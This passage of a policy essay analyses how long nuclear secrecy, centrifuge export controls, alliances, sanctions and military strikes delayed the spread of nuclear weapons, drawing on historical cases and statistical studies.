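| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 (or 1955) | 1 (or 3) | 4 (or 6) |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 | 3 |

France and China took a long time to get the fission bomb mostly because they started late. Hymans dates France's decision to build one to 1954 and China's to 1955, so both spent more than half of the lag without a weapons programme. China then went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in three years, while France took eight. American secrecy applied to both countries, so it can hardly explain that difference.

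The Soviet Union has two dates because its 1953 test got most of its power from fission, and Ord counts the 1955 test as its first true fusion bomb. Even the shorter lag is weak evidence of how much time secrecy bought, because the United States and the Soviet Union started almost together. Soviet physicists recommended a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria ignored them. At the end of January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would build one, and Stalin signed the orders for a Soviet version within about four weeks.

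Espionage seems to have mattered less this time. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an account of American ideas as of 1946. One Soviet team saw it, but a second team, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the design tested in 1953 came from Sakharov, and he finds no sign that intelligence contributed to it. The 1946 ideas were also a poor guide, because the Americans later changed their approach.

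Secrecy about test results may have caused a longer delay. Soviet leaders did not know how powerful the first American hydrogen explosion of November 1952 was, and their advisers were not sure that it was thermonuclear. In the spring of 1954 Soviet aircraft collected debris from a new series of American tests, and this time the scientists could tell that the explosions were thermonuclear. Holloway thinks this pushed them towards the design they tested in November 1955. If he is right, hiding the 1952 result delayed that design by up to about 16 months.

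### Knowing that it works

Ord argues that one of the most important secrets was that a bomb could be built. Before 1945 a government could not tell whether the job would take years or decades, and it might spend a fortune and get nothing. Hiroshima removed that doubt for every government. The Soviet project grew from about a thousand people to hundreds of thousands in the six years after Hiroshima, although Kurchatov already had most of the stolen information by then. No security rule could have protected this secret after the United States used the weapon.

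Secrecy can also reveal information. Soviet scientists guessed that an American bomb project existed when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals. In 1945 the Americans removed one sentence about a reactor problem from the second printing of their official history. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and concluded from the deletion that the problem was important.

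In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing how much a state could work out from public sources. The Nth Country Experiment was named after analysts' term for whichever state might get the bomb next. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a group that publishes declassified records, the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible weapon design. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

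Dobson and Selden could use only unclassified literature, though the laboratory let them use its computers. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of labour. After their final briefing, a veteran weapons designer told them that their bomb would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

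The experimenters said they had two advantages over the scientists of the 1940s. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of published research to read. James Frank, who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of new American PhDs. He also thought that blueprints convey much less than people imagine, because building a working weapon takes skills that engineers learn from practice and from each other. The experiment did not test those skills, because nobody built the design.

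It did not test the production of fissile material either. The project's report estimated that a plutonium complex would cost about $60 million to build and some $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Ord calculates that separating uranium-235 took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. The British report that reached Moscow in 1941 predicted the size of the explosion to within a factor of about four, but its estimate for the enrichment plant was too low by a factor of more than 40.

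Ord estimates that key ideas took between two months and two years to leak from the American and British programmes, and he expects AI developers to do no better. The Soviet Union had a description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but needed almost four more years to build one, largely because it had to find the uranium and make the plutonium.

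## How long did controls on gas centrifuges hold?

Making fissile material took up most of the Soviet Union's four years and most of the American wartime budget. The gas centrifuge later made this step far cheaper. It is a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, in which each stage passes its product to the next.

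*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison of wartime and centrifuge enrichment by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the US State Department. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thinks such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

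### A Soviet machine comes west

The Manhattan Project favoured centrifuges at first. According to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012), it gave all the work to Jesse Beams's laboratory at the University of Virginia, then dropped the method in 1944 because Beams could not make the machines work well enough. Wellerstein was reviewing an article in which Kemp argued that the eventual solutions to the centrifuge's problems relied on engineering older than the Manhattan Project. If Kemp is right, the United States could have had working centrifuges during the war. American officials instead concluded that centrifuges were not worth the effort and paid little attention to them for more than a decade.

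In the Soviet Union, captured German and Austrian scientists kept trying to develop centrifuges. Their work began slowly in the late 1940s, and one of them doubted that industry would ever use the machines. But in the early 1950s, the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe and his colleagues built one that ran reliably. The Soviet government let Zippe go in 1956. According to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), the US Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington for a briefing in early 1957, and he repeated his Soviet work at the University of Virginia from 1958 to 1960. The commission then had its contractor Union Carbide build a cascade of centrifuges, which a team of no more than 15 people did within 15 months.

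Nobody had kept this work very secret. Zippe's progress reports from Virginia appear to have been unclassified, and the West German and Dutch programmes, which aimed at cheap reactor fuel, were completely open. Brazil had already bought several machines. In February 1960 Algie Wells, the commission's head of international affairs, warned that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges, and that American secrecy would achieve little if the Germans kept publishing. The State Department replied that West Germany might refuse to classify its research, because secrecy could make its neighbours suspect a weapons programme.

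The United States resumed classifying its centrifuge work in 1960. Wellerstein points out that Americans then needed a security clearance to work on centrifuges, while Europeans, who had made the important advances, faced fewer restrictions. By 1965 the Dutch and West German governments were also keeping their work secret, but only under informal understandings, and West Germany strongly opposed making them formal.

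Wells's warning has held up well. By 2012, according to Kemp, at least 20 countries had built or acquired centrifuge technology.

### What Union Carbide thought secrecy was worth

Union Carbide's analysts also estimated how soon other countries could get a bomb using centrifuges. They reported in February 1960 that a small secret plant would "not be too difficult" to build, although they knew of nobody who had run even two connected centrifuges. They sorted countries into three classes by industrial development and revised their estimates in 1964, after the company had built its own cascade. The country examples below come from the 1964 study.

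| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial (Sweden, Japan, West Germany) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Intermediate (Brazil, India, Israel) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| Non-industrial (Egypt, Peru, Pakistan) | 8 years, with an industrial country's help | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment | No figure |

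The last column is a rare official estimate of how much delay secrecy would cause. Two or three years is slightly more than the one to two years that historians usually think spying saved the Soviet Union. The estimated delay is shorter for intermediate countries, perhaps because they needed more time for construction and for importing equipment, which American know-how would not have shortened much. The 1964 estimates "with knowledge" are close to the 1960 ones, which would make sense if the earlier analysts had assumed that the research would stay open.

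The analysts expected secrecy and export controls to be much more effective against non-industrial countries. They thought these countries could not develop centrifuges without help, even slowly, so denying them all help would have stopped them for as long as they stayed non-industrial.

The estimates cover only part of what there was to keep secret. By 1964 Zippe's original design had been public for several years, but the American work since then was still secret. Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964), in *Nth Power Evaluation*, the full version of the study, included Zippe's machine only for comparison and did not consider it practical even for a small plant. They wanted the United States and its allies to keep the newer work classified and to control exports of advanced machines and critical parts. They wrote that publishing that work would let more countries get a bomb using centrifuges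 and would shorten the time they needed. They expected future improvements to make a release even more harmful.

Levin and colleagues' estimates are also minimums: they give the shortest time in which a country could produce its first weapon, not the time a typical government would take. A country that took twice as long might simply have worked slowly, so only a faster one would show that an estimate was wrong.

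### Khan and his customers

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany pooled their centrifuge work in a consortium called Urenco. Their plants reached industrial scale in the 1970s, more than ten years after American officials rated the West German programme the most advanced in the world. The three countries wanted to produce fuel at a competitive price, which is harder than enriching enough uranium for one bomb, so their pace is a poor test of Union Carbide's figures.

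*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) recounts how India's 1974 nuclear explosion spurred Pakistan's weapons programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied centrifuge blueprints and took them home. He used the designs and his European contacts to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta. The United States and its allies tried to slow the project, but the National Security Archive calls their effort half-hearted, because Cold War priorities ruled out a forceful policy.

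Pakistan had weapons-grade uranium by 1983, according to Koch's history of the programme. That was nine years after the Indian test, the minimum Union Carbide had estimated for a non-industrial country with foreign help, and its analysts had named Pakistan as such a country. Counting instead from Pakistan's 1972 decision until it had a deliverable weapon gives 14 years, so neither count is shorter than that minimum.

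Khan later became a supplier himself. Iran received its first blueprints and components from his network in 1987. He also approached Iraq, which turned him down because it feared a sting operation. He sold equipment to Libya, and in the 1990s he passed centrifuge technology to North Korea.

| Programme | Start of centrifuge work | Result | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | Late 1940s | Reliable machine by the mid-1950s | Under 10 |
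| Pakistan | 1974 | Weapons-grade uranium in 1983 | 9 |
| Iran | 1987 | First complete cascade in 2006 | 19 |
| Iraq | 1987 | Test of a machine just before the 1991 war, which ended the programme | Unfinished after about 3.5 |
| Libya | Khan's sales, after 1987 | Gave up in 2003 without a working plant | Never |
| North Korea | 1990s | Plant shown to foreigners in 2010 | 11 to 20 |

Iran's 19 years are the most surprising, because Iran began with foreign designs and parts. The programme stayed secret for the first 15 years. By its own account, Iran first tested machines with small amounts of uranium gas in 1999, 12 years after the blueprints arrived. It suspended enrichment under diplomatic pressure in November 2003, resumed in January 2006, and that April began testing a cascade of 164 machines, which made tiny amounts of low-enriched uranium. Even without the suspension, Iran took about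 17 years, nearly twice Union Carbide's estimate for a non-industrial country with help, and the cascade was far short of a plant that could supply a bomb. Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful, so its leaders may not have been in a hurry. By 2014 it had about 19,000 centrifuges. Its plants were later sabotaged and, in 2025, bombed.

North Korea's progress is harder to date, because outsiders learn about its plants only when it reveals them or makes a mistake. In 2008 Wood and colleagues reported traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents but no sign of a plant. In November 2010 the government showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges at Yongbyon. Nobody outside the country knows whether it had been running another plant before that.

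If we judge the controls by whether they kept new countries from making bombs with centrifuges, they held for 23 years, from 1960, when the United States classified the technology, to 1983, when Pakistan produced weapons-grade uranium. Pakistan started work in 1974 and needed nine years. The first 14 years are weak evidence that the controls worked, since Pakistan was waiting for a reason to build a bomb, not for access to a design. The last nine are also a weak test, because Khan had the blueprints and the allies did not try very hard to stop him.

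The early Urenco designs kept spreading after Khan stole them. His copies supplied Pakistan first. Iran, Libya and North Korea later got the designs from him without needing spies. They started between about 12 and 25 years after the theft, so one leak kept shortening other countries' programmes for decades. Iraq got an old Urenco design separately, from disaffected German engineers.

### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

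In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls cover. He cites secret studies by the American and British governments that had reached similar conclusions. He thinks most accounts of proliferation, which concentrate on Khan, exaggerate how much a state needs a supplier.

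His evidence comes from 21 centrifuge programmes. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said he had studied their history, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and examined what a centrifuge requires. He concluded that technology was once a barrier but slowly stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s.

According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Some of these efforts were very small. Australia's began in the 1960s with two engineers and had three to six researchers during its first three years.

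Thirteen of the 20 countries Kemp studied, about two-thirds, built centrifuges without needing a supplier. This isn't a success rate, because his cases are countries that chose to work on centrifuges, and most of them made progress. The figure doesn't measure what share of all countries could build centrifuges without a supplier if they tried.

### A fixed requirement and rising skill

Kemp argues that the barrier has faded because the technology needed for a bomb has "remained static" while countries' own abilities have grown for half a century. In the 1950s, centrifuges required the best engineering and machine tools available. Ordinary industry has since moved well past that standard, so a country can now meet it just by developing its economy. Controls slow only the countries that are still below it.

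Some invented numbers show what this implies for the length of a delay. Suppose that a country has half the skill it needs and that its skill grows by 3 per cent a year. It reaches the requirement in about 23 years. Suppose that export controls then force it to make more of the parts itself, which raises the requirement by a fifth. That adds about six years. If skill grows by 6 per cent a year instead, the country reaches the original requirement in about 12 years and the controls add only about three. A country that already exceeds the higher requirement loses no time.

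The same control can therefore delay a poor country by several years and a rich one not at all, and its effect on any one country disappears as that country develops. This fits the Union Carbide classes, since the analysts considered help indispensable only for non-industrial countries. For the same reason, a 1964 estimate for a type of country should not be applied 40 years later to a country that was of that type then. Kemp's requirement stays fixed, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year.

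Costs fell, as Kemp describes. Levin and colleagues estimated in 1964 that a small facility with one of the newer designs would cost about $43.5 million to build, or roughly $330 million in 2014 prices, and $4.5 million a year to run. They thought that better machines might cut this by up to 75 per cent. Kemp's $20 million is about a sixteenth of that $330 million. The comparison is rough because the 1964 estimate also includes plants to prepare the uranium and make it into finished metal parts, and because Kemp was describing the cheapest case.

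The mechanism predicts speed less well. If the barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, programmes that started later should have gone faster. But Pakistan needed nine years from 1974, while Iran needed 19 from 1987 to reach a much more modest goal. Hymans found that whole bomb programmes also took longer and failed more often after 1970. Kemp's argument is about what a competent programme can achieve, and most governments that wanted the bomb after 1970 did not run competent programmes.

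### Failed programmes, foreign suppliers and better machines

Kemp explained the failures by telling MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been held back by their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. Controls can make such weaknesses worse, because a badly run programme that cannot buy a part has to invent a replacement. Kemp expects such weaknesses to matter in only a small subset of future cases. But the subset includes several of the governments that other countries most wanted to stop, so controls that work only on badly organised states could still be useful.

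*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation about illicit trade, describes the same period very differently. It concludes that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, the main countries of concern, could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. If so, export controls targeted the right weakness but failed because governments enforced them badly.

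The two views are closer than they seem. Kemp's independent successes include Italy and Sweden, which were rich, industrial and on good terms with the United States, while the presentation is about poorer countries that were seeking weapons. Buying abroad also doesn't prove that a country couldn't have built centrifuges on its own, since buying may just have looked quicker. The best evidence for the sceptics is Iraq's programme, which floundered until German engineers helped and then tested a machine within about three and a half years of starting. The best evidence for Kemp is that Iran and Libya bought the technology and still struggled, which suggests that access wasn't the main obstacle.

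A stronger reason for caution is that almost nobody was trying to stop the countries that succeeded alone. Until Pakistan, the states with centrifuges were mostly nuclear powers and their close allies, so their success doesn't show how they would have fared against sanctions, sabotage or a determined intelligence service. Kemp replies that export controls would not have stopped them, because they used nothing that those controls could have withheld. That answers the question about export controls, but force might still have stopped them.

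Countries that get centrifuges also don't necessarily build a bomb. Most of the countries in Kemp's study stopped at nuclear latency, the ability to make nuclear weapons without having made them. He thinks these states are satisfied with having the option because they face no serious threat and value their ties with the United States and its allies. His main recommendation is therefore that governments spend more effort on why states want weapons and less on their access to equipment. Jenkins supports this view and credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with much of the restraint.

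Latency offers much less protection with centrifuges than with older methods. Wood and colleagues calculate that a plant built to fuel a single commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year, and that its operators could switch to making it within days. IAEA inspections are meant to give other governments time to react, but a government with a large enough plant could have material for a bomb before they reacted. Secret plants are harder to guard against, because inspectors are unlikely to find one unless they already know where it is.

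Kemp does not want to abolish the controls, because they still force a country to develop centrifuges itself and spend time solving problems. They also limit access to high-performance machines and to other ways of making fissile material. The machines Khan took to Pakistan came from early Urenco designs, and his customers started with the same old technology. A country with weaker machines needs more of them for the same output, which makes its programme larger, slower and more expensive. On Kemp's account, the controls on basic centrifuges had stopped working by the 1980s, but those on the best ones still had some effect in 2014.

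## How much of the slow spread was due to controls, to choice and to force?

Secrecy and centrifuge controls seem to have delayed determined states by a few years each, which is too little to explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. American leaders expected many more. President Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (21 March 1963) that he was haunted by the feeling that the number of nuclear powers might rise from four to 10 by 1970, and to 15 or 20 by 1975. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reprints his earlier warning that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. There were five nuclear powers at the end of 1964 and seven in 1975, and there are nine today.

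Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which could mean that controls worked or that few states wanted the bomb. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit a strong nonproliferation regime with limiting the spread, while Robichaud credits the governments that decided against the bomb.

### The states that could have built a bomb

Kennedy's warning rested on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. According to Robichaud's article in Asterisk, McNamara named eight states that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected many more to follow because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

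Four of the eight did build a bomb, although India and South Africa did so after 1973. The four that did not were Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, all rich industrial countries. Pakistan and North Korea, which were much poorer and not among the eight, now have nuclear weapons. Technical ability was therefore a poor guide to who would build a bomb, though many analysts at the time assumed it was a good one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability to build nuclear weapons had yet resisted the temptation. He was generalising from the few states that had them then.

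American analysts got better at judging what governments intended. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), a study of close to 200 assessments from 1957 to 1966, found that almost 80 per cent of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s. A recheck using different programme dates found 49 per cent correct for 1957–58 and 83 per cent for 1960–66. Kennedy spoke during the accurate period, so his figures were probably too high because they counted the states that could build a bomb, not those that meant to.

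Most countries that could make their own fissile material never built a bomb. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries started at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant, a common test of this ability. Ten of them built a bomb, twelve had plants with some military connection but never got a weapon, and nine had only civilian plants.

The figure of 31 is generous because it includes plants that never ran and laboratories that could separate only small amounts of plutonium. Looser definitions give counts as high as 69 countries. Sagan (2010) criticises a Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. The number of countries with a working plant has been roughly constant since the early 1970s, but that may change. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment because the United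 States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. Enrichment would protect their fuel supply but would also give them latency.

Latency may be attractive in itself. From 1945 to 2000, a state with such a plant but no bomb was nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute than a similar state without one. The correlation may not be causal, but a government that believes such a plant deters attacks has a reason to stop short of building a bomb.

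### Help from abroad

If controls work by denying help, states that got help should have acquired the bomb more often. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, tested this on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted a country as aided if a more advanced nuclear state had helped it design a weapon, given it a significant amount of weapons-grade material or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He lists twelve such countries. Of the nine countries that acquired the bomb in that period, three had aid: China, Israel and Pakistan.

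Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies a country's chance of getting the bomb in a given year. Aid multiplied that chance by about eight, or by about 13 when he compared aided countries only with similar unaided ones. Among the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, aid multiplied it by a little over four, which is the most useful figure for judging how much aid helps a state that has already decided to seek the bomb.

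His published standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval of about 1.1 to 17 for that last number. Suppose an unaided programme has a 4 per cent chance of success each year, so that half of such programmes succeed within 17 years. Aid would cut that time to about 15 years at the low end of the interval, under four years at the central estimate and less than one year at the high end. Denying aid might therefore delay success by anywhere from about two years to about sixteen.

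Aided programmes were slow in practice. On Hymans's dates, the four aided states that built a bomb, China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea (which Kroenig lists as aided from 1997), took almost 18 years on average. The six that succeeded without aid took under six years. Weaker states need more help, so this comparison doesn't show that aid slows a programme, but it does show that aid did not make weak programmes quick. Eight of the twelve aided countries have never built a bomb, including Japan, which got French help with reprocessing from 1971.

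Industrial capacity mattered more than aid in Kroenig's results. A country that made its own steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity was about 31 times as likely to get the bomb in a given year as a similar country below that level. Export controls cannot take away this capacity, and Kemp's work on centrifuges suggests that more countries reach that level every decade. Kroenig concludes that a state's ability explains proliferation better than its wishes. But he also estimates that a long-running rivalry with another state, a measure of motive, multiplied the likelihood by almost 11, which is a larger effect than he found for aid, though much less certain.

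The aid measure also captures some motive, because suppliers did not choose recipients at random. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the mainland and wanted China to be able to deter one. The cases are also hard to classify. Kroenig presents Egypt as a country that failed because nobody would supply it, yet he also lists French help with reprocessing there from 1980.

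Researchers also disagree about whether civilian nuclear help spreads weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the odds. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that an energy programme also makes it harder to get away with building a bomb, because foreign intelligence agencies have more chances to notice suspicious purchases and the country could lose its supply of fuel and equipment. Both findings can be true, since Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller looked at energy programmes, and if they are, trade under inspection is itself a kind of control.

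### Allies, sanctions and the superpowers

Of the four rich states on McNamara's list that did not build nuclear weapons, Australia, Japan and West Germany had defence treaties with the United States. Sweden was neutral and had none. In Kroenig's model, a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state cut the yearly chance of getting the bomb by about 83 per cent, although the uncertainty range includes no effect. Among countries that already had a programme, the estimated cut was about 56 per cent and even less certain. Alliances may have most of their effect before a programme starts. That is hard to test, because researchers first have to decide which states were protected. Monteiro and Debs usually judge this by which side a nuclear power took in the state's most recent crisis with an adversary.

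The cases where sanctions worked best may also leave no trace. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions have rarely stopped a programme that was already running but have deterred other states from starting one. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that required penalties. After that, on his account, the only governments that started programmes had little to lose from a break with the United States.

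Hymans's start dates fit this well. Six of the 17 programmes he lists began between 1970 and 1978, including those of South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil, which all had defence ties with the United States. Only four began in the next three decades, in North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria, none of which was an American ally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty alone explains the dates less well, since it came into force in 1970, just before the busiest decade for new programmes. But governments also learned from India's 1974 test, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed at about the same time.

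Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the nonproliferation regime rests on collusion between the superpowers, which both preferred a world with few nuclear states and each restrained its own side. Robichaud describes a similar arrangement as a tacit partnership. The United States offered its allies protection if they gave up the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. This explains why so many capable states in both blocs stayed out, and why most of the later nuclear states were outside the two alliances. It doesn't give an estimate of the delay in years. It also leaves open whether to call the result constraint or choice, because a government that gives up the bomb in return for protection has been constrained and has also made a choice.

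Pressure sometimes backfired. Monteiro and Debs write that American laws of 1977 and 1978 cut off enriched uranium to countries that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina reacted by starting a secret enrichment plant and working with Brazil to get around the restrictions. The two countries dropped this policy after civilian presidents came to power, not because a supplier refused them something. The presidents opened formerly restricted plants to each other and in November 1990 signed a joint declaration renouncing nuclear tests.

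### Badly run programmes

Hymans has a different explanation for why programmes that began after 1970 took longer and failed more often. Building a bomb requires large numbers of scientists and engineers to do careful work for years. They do this best when political leaders respect their professional judgement. In states with weak institutions, leaders can interfere, and Hymans thinks they often ruin their own projects by doing so. He finds the alternative explanations (the leaders' will, the treaty, alliances, military threats and money) each useful but insufficient.

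Some of his evidence is strong. Most of the later states began with more nuclear experience than the first three, yet they took longer. Technical difficulty cannot explain that, unless the later states were less able to handle it. Libya, for example, had oil money and Khan's equipment and still failed. Iraq tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers before settling on an electromagnetic method. This suggests poor management but could also reflect trouble buying parts.

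The weakness of Hymans's thesis is that controls may have selected for badly run states. If the threat of sanctions deterred governments with strong institutions, rich economies and alliances with the United States, the states still seeking weapons would be the ones most likely to mismanage the effort. The slowdown Hymans describes would then be partly an effect of the nonproliferation regime, even though no export control delayed any particular project. His 17 cases cannot show whether this happened or whether mismanagement alone caused the slowdown.

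### Nine successes and nine variables

Kroenig's main model uses nine explanatory variables to account for nine acquisitions. Statisticians usually want around ten events for each variable, so the results could depend heavily on a few countries. Kroenig tested for this by removing China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time, and the effect of aid remained each time. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

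Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, found common problems in this kind of research. Researchers seldom test whether different start and end dates for nuclear programmes would change their results. Many models leave out prestige and bureaucratic power, or use poor proxies for factors such as the nonproliferation regime. Researchers often choose a method or dataset for convenience. Montgomery and Sagan use the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan to show the danger of relying on ready-made data, and they warn against basing policy on such results too quickly.

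Better data might not be enough to isolate the treaty's effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes the ideal experiment, which would compare our world with an otherwise identical one without the treaty. Nobody can run that experiment, and states chose whether and when to sign. Those that did not want the bomb had the least reason to refuse, so comparing members with non-members measures their intentions as much as the treaty's effect. It is no surprise that Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) found little systematic evidence that the nuclear powers' own postures and policies affect whether others seek weapons.

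### How many years did strikes and sabotage gain?

The effect of force looks easier to measure, because each attack has a known date. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, many of them on civilian sites under IAEA safeguards. Four attacks have shaped most of the debate.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had begun operating. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, but that doesn't show that the attack caused a ten-year delay. Hymans dates Iraq's dedicated weapons programme from 1982, the year after the attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 article that Petrovics cites, argues that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a harder, slower technical route, yet by 1991 the country was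 close to being able to build a weapon. If she is right, the attack slowed Iraq's technical work but also hastened its decision to seek a bomb, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

Defeat in the 1991 war stopped Iraq's nuclear programme, and UN inspectors then found and destroyed it. When American forces invaded twelve years later, in 2003, they found that Iraq had not rebuilt it. That delay was much longer and better documented than any achieved by air strikes alone, but the inspectors had such access only because Iraq had lost a war.

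Syria offers the best evidence that bombing can stop a nuclear project. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in September 2007, and there is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it in the 19 years since. American officials said that North Korea had helped to build it, so Syria may have been unable to replace it alone. But civil war broke out in 2011 and would probably have stopped a nuclear project anyway, so only the first four years are reasonably good evidence of the strike's effect. Hymans cautions that the project's purpose and end date remain uncertain.

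Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years, while sceptics inside and outside the government pointed out that enrichment had recovered. A rough calculation supports the sceptics. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges. By 2014 it had about 19,000, so it added around 2,500 a year. At that rate, replacing 1,000 would take about five months. The actual delay was probably longer, because this estimate leaves out the time engineers spent looking for the fault and any caution they showed afterwards.

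Estimates of how long the June 2025 attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ by a factor of four or more. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and American aircraft hit the main enrichment sites on 22 June. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of a few months in an early assessment that leaked within days. The director of the CIA said rebuilding key facilities would take years, and on 2 July a Pentagon spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be running some centrifuges again within months.

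These people were partly answering different questions. Rebuilding everything Iran had lost would take much longer than setting up a small plant to finish enriching material it already had. Before the attacks, the IAEA reported that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten weapons by the agency's measure if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in early July 2025, so they could not check what had happened to the stock. Each figure covers only the June 2025 attacks, and later attacks or repairs would change the total.

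An attack can also shorten the wait for a bomb by convincing a government that it needs one, moving the work underground or ending inspections. How much this matters depends on whether the government had already decided to build a bomb. Take a state with the necessary skills whose leaders have a 5 per cent chance each year of ordering one. Half of such states would give the order within about 13.5 years. A strike that adds two years to the work after the order gains nothing if it also raises that yearly chance to about 6 per cent, because the order would then typically come about two years sooner. If the state has already given the order, the strike can't bring it forward, so the two years are a gain unless the attack makes the leaders work harder.

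The numbers are invented, but they show why the strikes on Osirak and Syria support different conclusions about force. By Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq had not yet committed itself to a weapons program, while Syria was already building. The numbers also show why mistaken intelligence is so harmful. Hymans blames exaggerated estimates of what states could build for encouraging "preemptive" actions such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

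### Dividing the credit

By Bleek's count, 21 countries explored a nuclear weapons programme without getting the bomb, and fourteen of them never launched a dedicated programme. The other seven launched one but failed or have not finished. If these are roughly the same seven countries as in Hymans's table, their histories suggest what held each of them back.

| State | How the programme ended | Main explanation |
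| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | American protection and pressure | Alliance |
| Brazil | Civilian leaders reached an agreement with Argentina | Choice |
| Yugoslavia | Achieved little before it closed | Management |
| Libya | Gave up in 2003 without a working plant | Management, then diplomacy |
| Iraq | War in 1991, then UN inspectors | Force |
| Syria | Israel bombed the suspected reactor | Force |
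| Iran | Unfinished | Sanctions, sabotage, strikes and its own hesitation |

If South Korea and Brazil are counted with the fourteen, governments decided against the bomb in 16 of 21 cases, or about three-quarters. Force is the main explanation in two cases and poor management in another two, and Iran is the remaining case. Export controls are not the main explanation in any of the seven cases outside the fourteen, although they made several of those programmes slower and more expensive.

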